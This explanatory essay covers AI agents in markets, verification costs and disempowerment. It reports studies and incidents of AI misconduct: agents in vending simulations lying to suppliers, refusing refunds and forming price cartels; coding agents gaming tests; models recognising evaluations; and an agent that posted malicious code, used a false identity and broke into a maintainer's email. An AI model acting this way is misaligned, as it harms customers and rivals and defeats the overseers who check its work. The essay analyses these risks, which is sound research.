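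El and Zou repeated the experiments with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more often. Misrepresentation in sales and populism in elections rose by almost a fifth on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The effect on sales pitches therefore looks more robust than the effect on social media.

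They also tested Llama's sales pitches on people. Participants compared pitches from the trained and untrained models for 49 products and picked the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56 per cent. This is close to the gain with simulated customers. The statistical test overstates the result's certainty because it treats the 925 choices as independent, although they came from only 38 people. Participants also bought nothing and had no chance to discover a false claim. The experiment shows that training made pitches more persuasive to people, but not that people found the false ones more persuasive.

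### Whether other models do the same

The closest thing to a replication is *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), which trained a model of the same size, Qwen3-8B, to bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap. The model was rewarded only for its own profit, and another AI model rated its honesty from 0 to 4. Training it as a buyer lowered its honesty score by about 0.35 points, and training it as a seller lowered it by up to 0.72. With one training algorithm, the seller pushed the average price so high that the untrained buyer lost money.

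Training one model to play both buyer and seller led the pair to close fewer deals and, in some conditions, lose up to 14 per cent of the total available gain. In every scenario the buyer valued the product more than the seller did, so a deal could always benefit both.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also tested newer models that had not been trained to bargain. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 typically scored between 1 and 2 for honesty, where 1 means misleading but technically true and 2 means withholding information without lying. But being less than candid did not get them better prices. When a GPT-5.5 seller knew the buyer's limit and the buyer did not know the seller's, the seller got only 41 per cent of the gains. The uninformed side made bold opening offers, and the informed side settled too easily.

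Some leading models rarely lie for a company even when they have a reason to. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer service agents, in cases where a written rule entitled the customer to something, such as a refund. The study first confirmed that each model knew what the customer was owed, then gave the model a business reason to refuse, without telling it to lie. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 lied in less than 2 per cent of cases on average, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half. Explicit instructions to lie made most models much less honest, but GPT-5.5 still refused to lie every time.

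The same researchers trained some small open models to favour the company, which did not significantly increase how often they lied. Training on honest answers made them lie less. So pressure to please an employer does not always make a model dishonest, at least with small amounts of training. Whether a model lies more may depend on whether lying is rewarded during training. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that agents which revised their own strategies to win competitions became more deceptive. Agents guided towards honesty could also win, but they needed more forceful rhetoric and their strategies worked less well in new settings.

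### Simulated businesses run by AI agents

In a longer test, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. The agent starts with $500, and its score is its bank balance at the end. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. Andon Labs, which tests AI systems for safety, also checks the agents' messages and reasoning for misconduct.

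Early agents struggled to run the business at all. In one run of the original *Vending-Bench* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated a delivery as having arrived when it had not, failed to restock the machine and tried to close the business. It then complained about the daily fees it still owed. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) shows how much agents had improved by September 2026.

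| Model | Average final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six games against other agents |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments and refused most refunds |
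| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but joined no cartels |

Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure available or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up, so the agents were not simply misremembering. For example, Opus 5.5 told a supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35. It had asked its current supplier for the lower price and failed to get it. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price.

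Lying helped in that negotiation, but the most profitable agent did not need to lie. Opus 5.5 lied and earned the least of the five. Comparisons between models can't isolate the effect of honesty, because the models differ in many other ways. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes an earlier Claude model that behaved much better than its predecessors and earned less. But Andon Labs suspected that it earned less because its long reasoning made it condense its memory more often and forget things.

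Whether an agent's misconduct hurts customers depends on who loses the money. A supplier that believes a false quote loses money, but people who buy from the machine may pay less if the agent passes on the saving. Refusing refunds takes money directly from customers, and a reader can't tell the two cases apart from the profit figure alone.

If agents recognise that they are in a test, their behaviour is a weaker guide to how they would act in a real business. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in a simulated year of running a vending machine after repeatedly suspecting that it was in a test. It recalled details from the paper describing the simulation, treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and placed only small orders. Other agents that recognise the test without mentioning it could behave better because they think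 they are being watched, or worse because they think no real person will be hurt.

### Keeping prices high

AI agents running vending machines on the same street can also raise profits by agreeing not to compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the agents paid $1.50 for each drink and agreed to charge at least $2.15. GPT-5.6 Sol immediately charged $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, GPT-5.6 Sol asked the simulated management to penalise Opus 5.

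This cartel failed because one member cheated, as members of human cartels often do. But agents keep trying to form cartels. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed them in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times in its September games and rejected it every time. This large change from Opus 5 suggests that developers can train models not to collude, though the games alone do not show what caused the change.

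High prices are easier to maintain when rivals can react quickly to a price cut. Suppose two competing vending machines sell 100 bottles of water a day between them. Each bottle costs $1.50 to supply and both machines charge $2.50, so each makes a profit of $50 a day. If one cuts its price to $2.49, it sells all 100 bottles and makes $99, a gain of $49 a day until the other reacts. Suppose the other then sells at cost for a week, which leaves both with no profit and costs the first machine $350. If the reaction takes ten days, the price cut gains $490, which is more than the $350 loss. If software reacts within an hour, the cut gains only about $2, so both machines make more profit by continuing to charge $2.50.

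Pricing software can learn to collude without anyone proposing a deal. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple learning algorithms set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. The algorithms could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, but they learned to charge more than competitive prices. They also learned to answer a price cut with a temporary price war before returning to high prices. Sara Fish and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that pricing agents built on language models also kept prices high, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions changed how high.

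The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad et al., 2024) found that stations which adopted the software raised their margins only if they had local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins rose only after both had adopted it. This is what one would expect if the software weakened competition, since better demand prediction alone should also have raised margins at stations without competitors. But the researchers had no list of adopters, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices.

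More capable AI might make this problem worse or better. Hadfield and Koh describe research suggesting that learning algorithms collude because they explore too little. An algorithm that stops experimenting early may never find out that a lower price would earn more. Forcing it to keep experimenting moves prices towards the competitive level. In a related model of financial trading, algorithms that lose money by chance after trading aggressively learn to avoid aggressive trades, and all of them end up trading cautiously. If these explanations are right, better learners might compete harder. But the vending agents proposed price floors because they understood what they could gain, and a better understanding of rivals would help an agent collude in this way.

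### Working harder for the same prize

A firm can also profit from AI without deceiving or overcharging anyone, by winning customers from a rival with an equally good product. Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 100, such as the profit from a fixed group of customers. Each chooses an amount of effort, x for one firm and y for the other, and each unit of effort costs c. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, so the first firm's expected profit is:

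100 × x / (x + y) − c × x

The firm adds effort until one more unit raises its expected winnings by c, which happens when 100 × y / (x + y)² = c. Since the firms are alike, they choose the same effort, and setting x = y gives x = 100/(4c). Each firm therefore spends 25, has an even chance of winning and expects a profit of 50 − 25 = 25.

Suppose AI halves c. Each firm doubles its effort but still spends 25, wins half the time and expects a profit of 25. If the extra effort does nothing for customers, neither they nor the firms gain.

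Neither firm can safely refuse the cheaper technology. If only one adopts it, that firm wins two-thirds of the time and its expected profit rises to about 44, while its rival's falls to about 11. Once both adopt it, their expected profits return to their original level. An early adopter could truthfully report that AI had raised its profit by more than three-quarters, yet the economy as a whole would have gained nothing.

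Job applications can work this way. If AI halves the time it takes to tailor an application, two equally suitable candidates may each send twice as many and have the same chance of a job as before. Employers then have twice as many applications to read, and the model doesn't include this extra work. But if AI helps a good candidate who writes poorly show what she can do, the extra effort improves the match between people and jobs.

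Advertising can increase total sales or merely help firms compete for the same customers. If two brands of washing powder both double their advertising, the adverts may cancel each other out. Adverts for a cheap hearing aid, however, can increase total sales and benefit buyers who did not know it existed. If AI makes adverts cheaper, statisticians who adjust for the lower price will record more output from advertising agencies. This need not raise GDP, because advertising is an input for the firms that buy it, and when their adverts cancel out, they use more of it to make the same sales.

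AI has made it very cheap to produce and release music. Deezer, a French streaming service, reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which on peak days is more than half of all uploads. These tracks make up only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. In 2025, up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent, as when software plays a track repeatedly to collect royalties. When a service divides a fixed pot of money according to streams, each fraudulent stream takes money from other musicians and gives listeners nothing. But the small share of streams suggests that most AI-generated tracks never reach listeners. Deezer labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations.

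### What ties profit back to customers

El and Zou's simulated customers chose once and never received the product, but in many markets a deceived buyer finds out and leaves. Suppose an honest demonstration of a tutoring app wins 50 of every 100 families. They stay for ten months on average and each bring in £10 of profit a month, or £5,000 in all. An exaggerated demonstration wins 60 families, but if they see through it and leave after four months, the firm earns only £2,400. Exaggeration earns the firm more only if families take more than about eight months to notice. A firm selling something people buy once, such as a watch case, has a stronger temptation to exaggerate.

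Reputation can protect people who buy only once, because earlier customers can warn them. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a marketplace where AI merchants wrote their own listings. Under competitive pressure, the merchants made up features in 63 to 80 per cent of listings despite instructions to be honest. This is far more than El and Zou found, but the task encouraged merchants to make things up, because they saw only some of a product's real features, could read their rivals' listings and sold more when they advertised more.

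The platform in the simulation could not check which features were real, so it relied on complaints. Yang and colleagues lowered a merchant's reputation by:

k × (1 + λ × r) × (complaint rate − τ), or by nothing if complaints are below τ

Here r is the merchant's current reputation from 0 to 1, k sets the overall strength of the penalty, and τ allows for mistaken complaints. With their values of τ = 7.5 per cent and λ = 3.6, an honest merchant with a complaint rate of 5 per cent loses nothing. At a complaint rate of 17.5 per cent, a merchant with no reputation loses 0.1k and one with a perfect reputation loses 0.46k. Trusted merchants face a heavier penalty because customers check their claims less carefully, so each lie produces fewer complaints.

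The merchants made up far fewer features once doing so lost them sales, but they also needed a short note, after their reputation fell, that prompted them to reconsider what they had done. Explaining the reputation rule in advance did not produce the same self-correction. A real platform would also need a reason to impose the penalty. If it earns commission on every sale, it may be reluctant to reduce the sales of a popular but dishonest merchant.

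Trust can also make each lie more profitable. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, simulated customers caught about 72 per cent of the lies told by the models that lied most when they began with little trust in the company, but about 32 per cent when they began with high trust. So although a firm with a good reputation has more to lose from lying, it is also less likely to be caught.

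New firms can also discipline old ones. If two vending machines charge $2.50 for water, a third that charges $2.40 can take their customers, and AI buying agents that compare every price would make this easier. AI also makes it cheaper to start a business. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents devise their own businesses and try to make a profit in the real world. In early results, 15 of these businesses had made 12 sales in total, and each had lost between $18 and $503. Starting a business seems to be much easier than finding customers for it. If new firms have to advertise to find customers, having more of them can also mean more wasted spending. With ten equal rivals for the prize of 100, total spending rises from 50 to 90.

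Competition between AI advisers may help customers even if no adviser fully shares their goals. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina et al., 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a user who consults several advisers can do about as well as she would with one that fully shares her goals. The main condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' goals is close to the user's.

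For the traveller in the earlier example, hotel B is worth £3 more than hotel A at the same price. Suppose two advisers both care about her welfare, but one also earns £5 if she books A and the other earns £5 if she books B. The commissions cancel out on average, so the advisers' average goal ranks the hotels as she would. If she is about to book A, the second adviser gains by telling her why B is better. If both advisers earn their commission from A, no weighting of their goals cancels it, and neither gains by mentioning B.

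## What firms' own measures miss when AI agents do the work

An owner who wants profit has to give an AI agent a more immediate target, such as closed support tickets, passed software tests or minutes of use. The agent may hit that target without earning the firm anything. Even an owner who cares only about money therefore has a Goodhart problem, on top of any harm that pursuing profit does to customers.

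### Why machine learning favours goals that are easy to measure

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led alignment work at OpenAI, described how this could go wrong across a whole society in *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019). Suppose a campaign wants Bob to vote for Alice. It can try many messages and send more of the ones that work. But trial and error is little help to a friend who wants to help Bob work out whether electing Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because nobody can score that within a week. The friend has to understand why a piece of advice would be good for Bob.

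Organisations already find it easier to persuade people than to inform them well. Christiano argues that machine learning widens this gap because it can search through a huge number of strategies but needs a score to guide the search. He expects institutions to give AI proxies for what they care about, and those proxies to fail as the AI improves. Police forces would reduce complaints, eventually by suppressing them. Companies would use profit as the measure of the value they deliver to consumers, and eventually most of that profit would come from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft.

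For a while, people would notice such problems and improve the proxies. But as the economy became more complex, improving the proxies would become too hard for humans. People would hand that job to AI as well, and have to give it another measurable goal. Most people would be getting richer in the meantime, so they could reasonably disagree about whether anything was wrong.

The prediction about companies also depends on courts, rivals and customers falling behind the AI that companies use. Theft is unprofitable where thieves are usually caught, and a firm's victims could have capable AI too.

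### Whether people would notice and stop

Critics of the essay pointed out that people have misapplied powerful optimisers before and come to little harm. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a fast way to solve many planning problems, and he later used it to plan his own diet. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. When he took vinegar off the list of foods, the next answer included 200 stock cubes a day. After a few more attempts he gave up and ate sensibly. Similarly, YouTube first recommended whatever people clicked on and later changed its system to account for viewers' opinions.

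Dantzig could read the diet his program proposed before anyone bought the food, though. An AI agent may act before anyone has read its plan, and its mistakes may be harder to spot than gallons of vinegar in a diet.

Critics also asked why measurement should matter more than the other weaknesses of machine learning, such as its need for huge amounts of data or its poor grasp of cause and effect. The best reply is that more capable AI can overcome those weaknesses, but making an AI better at optimising does not by itself improve the goal it is given.

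In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman doubted that a slow decline would last. He argued that people whose AI did roughly what they intended would use it to build better AI and to undo harms such as feeds designed to maximize clicks. If they had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose control altogether. Christiano said at the time that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

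Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, gives five reasons why people who saw the harm might still fail to stop it:

- A firm that gives up a bad proxy alone may lose business to rivals that keep it.
- People who profit from the proxy can lobby against new rules.
- The statistics look good, so the harm is open to dispute.
- People come to depend on the AI and lose the skills they would need to replace it.
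- The AI may resist correction, because a shutdown would lower its score.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on the post, thought dependence and resistance mattered most. A single firm can become dependent on an agent quite early. If it dismisses the accountants whose work the agent has taken over, it loses the people who could check the agent's accounts.

One of Clarke's precedents is CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and that affects officers' promotion and pay. In one year, New York's reported crime rate was down by 80 per cent, but officers said in interviews that the true fall was about 40 per cent. Clarke thinks it plausible that pressure to improve the figures left cities less safe than they would have been without CompStat. But a 40 per cent fall would still be a great improvement, and departments introduced other successful reforms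 at the same time, so it is hard to tell whether CompStat made cities safer or less safe. Clarke considers such precedents far from decisive.

### Learning to please the grader

By November 2026 Christiano was far more worried than he had been in 2019. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he told an audience in Toronto there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*, Christiano means by "takeover" that AI systems pursue their own goals and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

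Christiano's explanation starts with how developers train AI. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. This teaches the model to get a high score, which is not the same as helping. He described a safety evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a task. When the software's maintainer obstructed it, the agent used a false identity to argue that the request was reasonable, and it broke into the maintainer's email.

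A takeover is closer to the danger in the second half of Christiano's 2019 essay, about AI systems that seek influence, than to the slow decline he described in the first half. Even without a takeover, a firm can lose money to an agent that games its score, but Christiano is more hopeful about this problem. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects that better graders, and fixes for the tricks models use to score well, will keep helping for the next few generations of models.

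Software provides the clearest examples of such tricks, because a program can pass every test and still not do what the customer wanted. Suppose a firm asks an agent for a program that calculates delivery charges, and tests it on 20 past orders. The agent could write a program that stores the 20 correct answers, which would pass every test but fail on the next order. Pinter (2026) notes in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* that researchers have documented coding agents exploiting tests in controlled experiments.

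Testing a model before buying it helps less than firms might hope. Christiano said in Toronto that AI systems can recognise a test and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

Firms have also set poor targets for their own staff. Some have made AI use a goal and measured it in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A token count may be a fair sign of who has learned to use the new tools, as long as it doesn't affect anyone's standing. Once it does, people can raise it by having an agent redo finished work. If tokens cost £4 per million and two programmers build the same feature, one with 2 million tokens and the other with 20 million, the second costs the firm £72 more but ranks higher. A manager who rewarded low token use instead would discourage people from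 trying the tools.

### Cheap work and costly checking

A firm can protect itself by checking what its agents have done. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the capacity to check will replace intelligence as the limit on economic growth as AI approaches artificial general intelligence. In their account, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and knowledge accumulate, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on people's time, their experience and how long the consequences take to appear.

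They divide work into four zones according to these costs. The examples here are illustrations.

| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone, such as a short piece of code that visibly works | Runaway risk zone, such as a thirty-year maintenance plan for a bridge |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone, such as a haircut | Pure tacit zone, such as a mentor's influence on a young scientist |

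Chat, images and short pieces of code were the first AI products to spread widely because users can judge each of them in seconds. Users need much longer to judge the work of an agent that spends days on one task.

Suppose a report takes £400 of a consultant's time to write and £120 of an expert's time to check. If an agent can write it for £1, the total cost falls from £520 to £121. If the agent's price then falls to 10p, the firm saves only another 90p, because nearly all the remaining cost is checking.

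The firm may be tempted to skip the check. Suppose one report in twenty contains a serious error that would cost the firm £1,000 and its clients £3,000. Checking then prevents an average loss of £200 per report, more than the £120 it costs. But the firm would bear only £50 of that loss, so it saves an average of £70 per report by not checking. Catalini and colleagues call the cost that unverified work imposes on others a "Trojan Horse" externality. They fear a "hollow economy", in which measured output soars while agents satisfy the measures and neglect what people wanted. Clients who can sue or take their business elsewhere would make the firm bear more of the loss and give it more reason to check.

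Catalini and colleagues expect the gap between what agents can do and what people can check to widen, partly because people become experts by doing routine work. Junior lawyers learn to spot a bad contract by drafting many ordinary ones. If agents do all the drafting, fewer people will be able to check contracts in twenty years. Senior experts also have an incentive to turn what they know into training data, which helps automate their own work.

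Having one AI check another's work can give false confidence. Suppose 5 per cent of an agent's reports contain an error, and a checking AI catches nine in ten errors of every kind. After checking, 0.5 per cent of reports still contain an error. But suppose both run on the same underlying model, and the checker always misses half of the agent's errors and catches nine in ten of the rest. Then 2.75 per cent of reports still contain an error. A second checker that always misses the same errors would only reduce this to about 2.5 per cent.

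The gap need not keep widening. A computer can check every step of a formal mathematical proof, however long, although someone still has to check that it proves the right theorem. Firms can also check a sample. If an expert reads 60 reports chosen at random from 10,000 and finds no errors, the firm can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the reports contain an error the expert would have recognised. Reading the sample costs £7,200, compared with £1.2 million for all 10,000. Sampling works as long as the agent cannot tell which reports the expert will read and the expert can recognise the errors.

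### An agent that divides its capacity

Prices could also give agents a reason to do useful work, even when nobody checks on them. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models an economy in which each firm owns an amount A of AI capacity. The firm's AI agent spends part of this capacity, b, on an unauthorised task that raises its own score, such as passing a test without solving the problem. It uses the rest, A − b, for work the firm can sell. The owner knows what the agent is after but cannot control how it uses the capacity. The agent chooses b to maximise:

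m(X) × Π(A − b) + ψ × log(1 + b/b₀)

Here Π is the firm's profit, and m(X) is the fraction of it that people can expect to keep, given the total capacity X that agents across the economy divert. The weight ψ describes how much the agent values its score, and b₀ determines how quickly further diversion stops adding to it. The agent is like the worker in multitask theory who divides effort between two tasks, except that the owner cannot change the agent's rewards.

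Diverting one more unit costs the agent m × Πₐ, where Πₐ is the profit from one more unit of useful capacity. It adds ψ/(b₀ + b) to the agent's score. The agent keeps diverting until the two are equal:

m × Πₐ = ψ / (b₀ + b), so b = ψ / (m × Πₐ) − b₀

Suppose ψ is 10, b₀ is 1 and m × Πₐ is 2. The agent then diverts 10/2 − 1 = 4 units. If useful work becomes more rewarding and m × Πₐ rises to 2.5, the agent diverts 3 units. If m × Πₐ falls to 1.6, it diverts 5.25. The agent diverts nothing when m × Πₐ is 10 or more, so an agent can have a flawed objective and never act on it if useful work is rewarding enough.

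### How prices restrain the agent

If agents everywhere divert more, firms have less useful AI for their employees to work with, so they want fewer employees. Wages fall until everyone has a job again. Each remaining unit of useful AI then earns more profit, because useful AI is scarcer and the labour it works with is cheaper. This makes further diversion more costly to the agents, an effect Pinter calls price discipline.

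In one of Pinter's numerical examples, a 1 per cent increase in labour raises output by 0.4 per cent and a 1 per cent increase in useful AI raises it by 0.2 per cent. If useful AI falls by half, output and wages both fall by about 13 per cent. The profit from one more unit of useful AI then rises by 74 per cent, compared with 59 per cent if wages had stayed the same. Lower wages therefore give firms more reason to keep their agents doing useful work, at the workers' expense.

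Pinter considers an economy in which the share of tasks that still need people falls from 65 to 55 per cent while AI capacity stays the same. The restraint from wages weakens because wages matter less to firms, but useful AI work also becomes more profitable, and the share of capacity that agents divert falls from 11.4 to 6.6 per cent. Output rises by about 5 per cent and wages fall by about 11 per cent.

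Prices discipline an agent only if it cares to some degree about profit. An agent that cared only about its score would ignore them. The model also assumes that everything firms sell benefits people and that no customers are deceived, so an agent that spent all its capacity on misleading sales pitches would count as perfectly well behaved if the pitches raised profit.

### When agents expect other agents to misbehave

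Diversion at one firm can harm others. Pinter mentions a hacking incident in July 2026 that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the model, diversion raises the probability q of a disaster that hits every firm, and only a fraction ρ of output survives it:

q = 1 − e^(−ξX) and m = 1 − q + ρq

The parameter ξ is how sensitive the risk is to diversion. The disaster reduces profits but not the agents' scores, since an agent can get credit for passing a test today even if its firm loses the income later. Expecting a disaster therefore makes useful work less attractive to agents. In the example with ψ = 10, suppose agents come to expect that firms will keep only 80 per cent of their profits. Then m × Πₐ falls from 2 to 1.6, and diversion rises from 4 units to 5.25, which raises the risk further. If a disaster reduced the agents' scores in the same proportion as profits,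 this feedback would disappear.

The same economy can reach very different outcomes depending on what agents expect of one another. Pinter finds three possible outcomes for one set of parameters, which assumes that a disaster destroys 99 per cent of output. The probabilities and output levels below follow from the model's equations.

| Share of capacity diverted | Probability of disaster | Output before any disaster, compared with no diversion |
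|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 99% |
| 35% | 83% | 92% |
| 87% | 99% | 66% |

Agents have the same goals in all three rows. When they expect little diversion, useful work is worthwhile and they divert little, but when they expect a lot, they divert a lot. The middle outcome is unstable because a small error in what agents expect would grow until the economy reached one of the other two. A small increase in ψ can also eliminate the best outcome, which in this example exists when ψ is 0.023 but not when it is above about 0.027.

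These parameters are extreme, since even the best outcome has a one-in-seven chance of destroying almost everything. The example therefore shows that a bad outcome can sustain itself, but not that this is likely. Pinter also proves that there is only one outcome if the risk responds weakly enough to diversion.

It is unclear whether having many firms rely on one AI provider would help. Pinter considers a single controller that directs the agents of many firms and takes its own influence on the economy into account. Such a controller would divert less because a disaster would hurt all its clients at once. But useful work also raises the wages its clients pay, which gives the controller a reason to divert more, and either effect can be larger.

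### Where more AI means less diversion

Pinter next lets firms choose how much AI capacity to install. When all firms make the same kind of product, they install too much. Each firm treats wages and the risk of disaster as fixed, but when every firm adds capacity, wages rise, agents divert more and a disaster becomes more likely. In one example, firms install 1 unit each, but people would be best off with about 0.86.

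This conclusion can reverse in an economy with two industries. In Pinter's example, finished products need both software and devices, and agents divert 61 per cent of AI capacity in software but only 0.25 per cent in devices. If device makers install more AI, they produce more devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. Software agents then earn more from useful work, so they divert less. Each extra unit of capacity in devices lowers total diversion by about 0.02 units, whereas an extra unit in software raises it by about 0.63. People would gain from a little more AI in devices and a little less in software.

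Pinter checked this with 27 combinations of the weights that agents put on their scores. Expanding AI in devices made people better off in 25 of them but lowered total diversion in only 14. In the other 11 cases where people were better off, the extra production was worth more than the added risk.

The fall in total diversion depends on software and devices being hard to substitute for each other. If buyers can easily switch between them, making more devices barely raises the price of software but still pushes up wages. Beyond a certain point, the software agents divert more. A rule about AI capacity that suits one industry may therefore harm another, and a regulator would need to know a great deal about how the two are connected to tell whether the rule would help or harm.

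### Why more checking does not always help

In Pinter's model, owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for code that doesn't do the job. Verification reduces ψ. In the earlier example, reducing ψ from 10 to 5 cuts diversion from 4 units to 1.5, if nothing else changes.

But when every firm does this, agents do more useful work, so firms want more employees and wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable. If m × Πₐ falls from 2 to 1.8, diversion is about 1.8 units instead of 1.5. Each owner paid for verification expecting wages to stay the same, so each gets less from it than they planned. Pinter finds that without the risk of a shared disaster, firms would spend slightly too much on verification. With that risk, they may spend too much or too little, because each firm's verification also protects the others.

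People reliably gain if all firms move a little money from AI capacity to verification, starting from the split firms would choose for themselves. Better control makes up for the smaller capacity, so useful output stays about the same while diversion and the risk of disaster both fall. Catalini and colleagues also want firms to invest more in verification, and Pinter's result is a reason to fund it from the budget for more AI. The result depends on verification making gaming less attractive. If agents learn to game the hidden tests too, the firm could end up with less capacity and no better control.

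### Asking AI models for the numbers

How much this matters depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Pinter asked four AI models, one each from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok families, to estimate them for an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms. Each model gave three assessments, which covered how strongly agents value their scores, how likely a disaster would be if agents diverted 10 per cent of capacity, and how much income would remain afterwards.

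With the AI models' central estimates, agents divert between 1 and 6.6 per cent of capacity, and the probability of a disaster is between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent. Every set of central estimates leads to a single outcome, with no separate high-diversion state. These results are less reassuring than they seem because the AI models supplied most of the answer. In its first assessment, for example, Claude estimated that agents would divert 2 per cent of capacity if there were no shared risk, and Pinter's equations turned this into 2.011 per cent.

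If those estimates are about right, the exercise indicates that shared risk adds little to diversion, but it cannot test the estimates themselves. The four models were probably trained on many of the same documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among twelve independent experts would be. Their more pessimistic scenarios are also very different from the central ones, and two of the pessimistic scenarios imply a probability of disaster of about 68 and 83 per cent. Pinter chose other important numbers without using the models, including how quickly further diversion stops adding to an agent's score.

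Pinter suggests estimating the model from data on how much capacity agents divert and how they respond to prices and to firms' reward rules. Firms could record how much computing power each agent uses, but they would still have to work out how much of it was useful. If an agent passes a test without solving the problem, the firm's records will show a completed task until someone checks the work.

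## What happens when people are no longer the main workers and buyers

Pinter's model assumes that wages adjust until everyone has a job, and that people benefit from whatever firms sell. These are reasonable assumptions about an economy in which people do most of the work and most of the buying. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that markets have served people largely because markets depended on them as workers and buyers, and that AI could end this dependence even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

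### Why markets have needed people

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and for over a century about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to paying workers. The economy is therefore mostly people making things for other people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas don't have to care about the shopper to supply it, because each of them earns something by doing so. Shoppers can buy it because most of them earn money by working too.

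People sometimes use their influence as workers and buyers deliberately, by striking, boycotting a company or refusing to work in an industry they think harmful. But most of their influence is unintended. Every purchase gives firms a reason to make more of what people want, and the need for skilled workers and willing soldiers has given governments a reason to educate people and extend their political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy without it.

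Labour's share of income has stayed surprisingly high through two centuries of automation. Alex Imas told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that some economists think the American share has fallen in the last 20 or 30 years, while others attribute the fall to changes in accounting. In the same interview, the economist Phil Trammell said that, in a sense, nobody has yet automated any product completely. Even for American computers and electronics, capital receives only about half of the income once workers further down the supply chain are counted. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. For example, a calculator does the arithmetic but someone has to know which sum to do, whereas AI could do both.

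### From wages to spending power

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to replace people with AI. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to a rival whose AI decides faster. Copying an AI accountant takes only computing power, while training a human accountant takes years. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people, but have few such obligations for AI. If students expect AI to take over accountancy, fewer will train as accountants, which gives firms another reason to use AI.

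As income moves from workers to the owners of AI, households have less to spend unless they own capital or the government shares the gains with them. Firms then have less reason to make what those households want. This could happen even if pay is rising now. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages grow at first, then collapse before AI has taken over every task.

Suppose a group of people earns 70 per cent of all wages and owns 30 per cent of all capital. The table shows how the group's share of national income changes as the labour share falls from 60 to 10 per cent.

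| Group's share of national income | Labour gets 60%, capital 40% | Labour gets 10%, capital 90% |
|---|---|---|
| From wages | 42% | 7% |
| From capital | 12% | 27% |
| Total | 54% | 34% |

The group's share falls by more than a third, but its income falls only if the economy grows by less than 59 per cent over the same period. That much growth takes about 20 years at 2.4 per cent a year and about five years at 10 per cent. People who earned the same wages but owned no capital would see their share fall from 42 to 7 per cent, so the economy would have to grow to six times its size to keep their income from falling. That would take almost 20 years even at 10 per cent a year.

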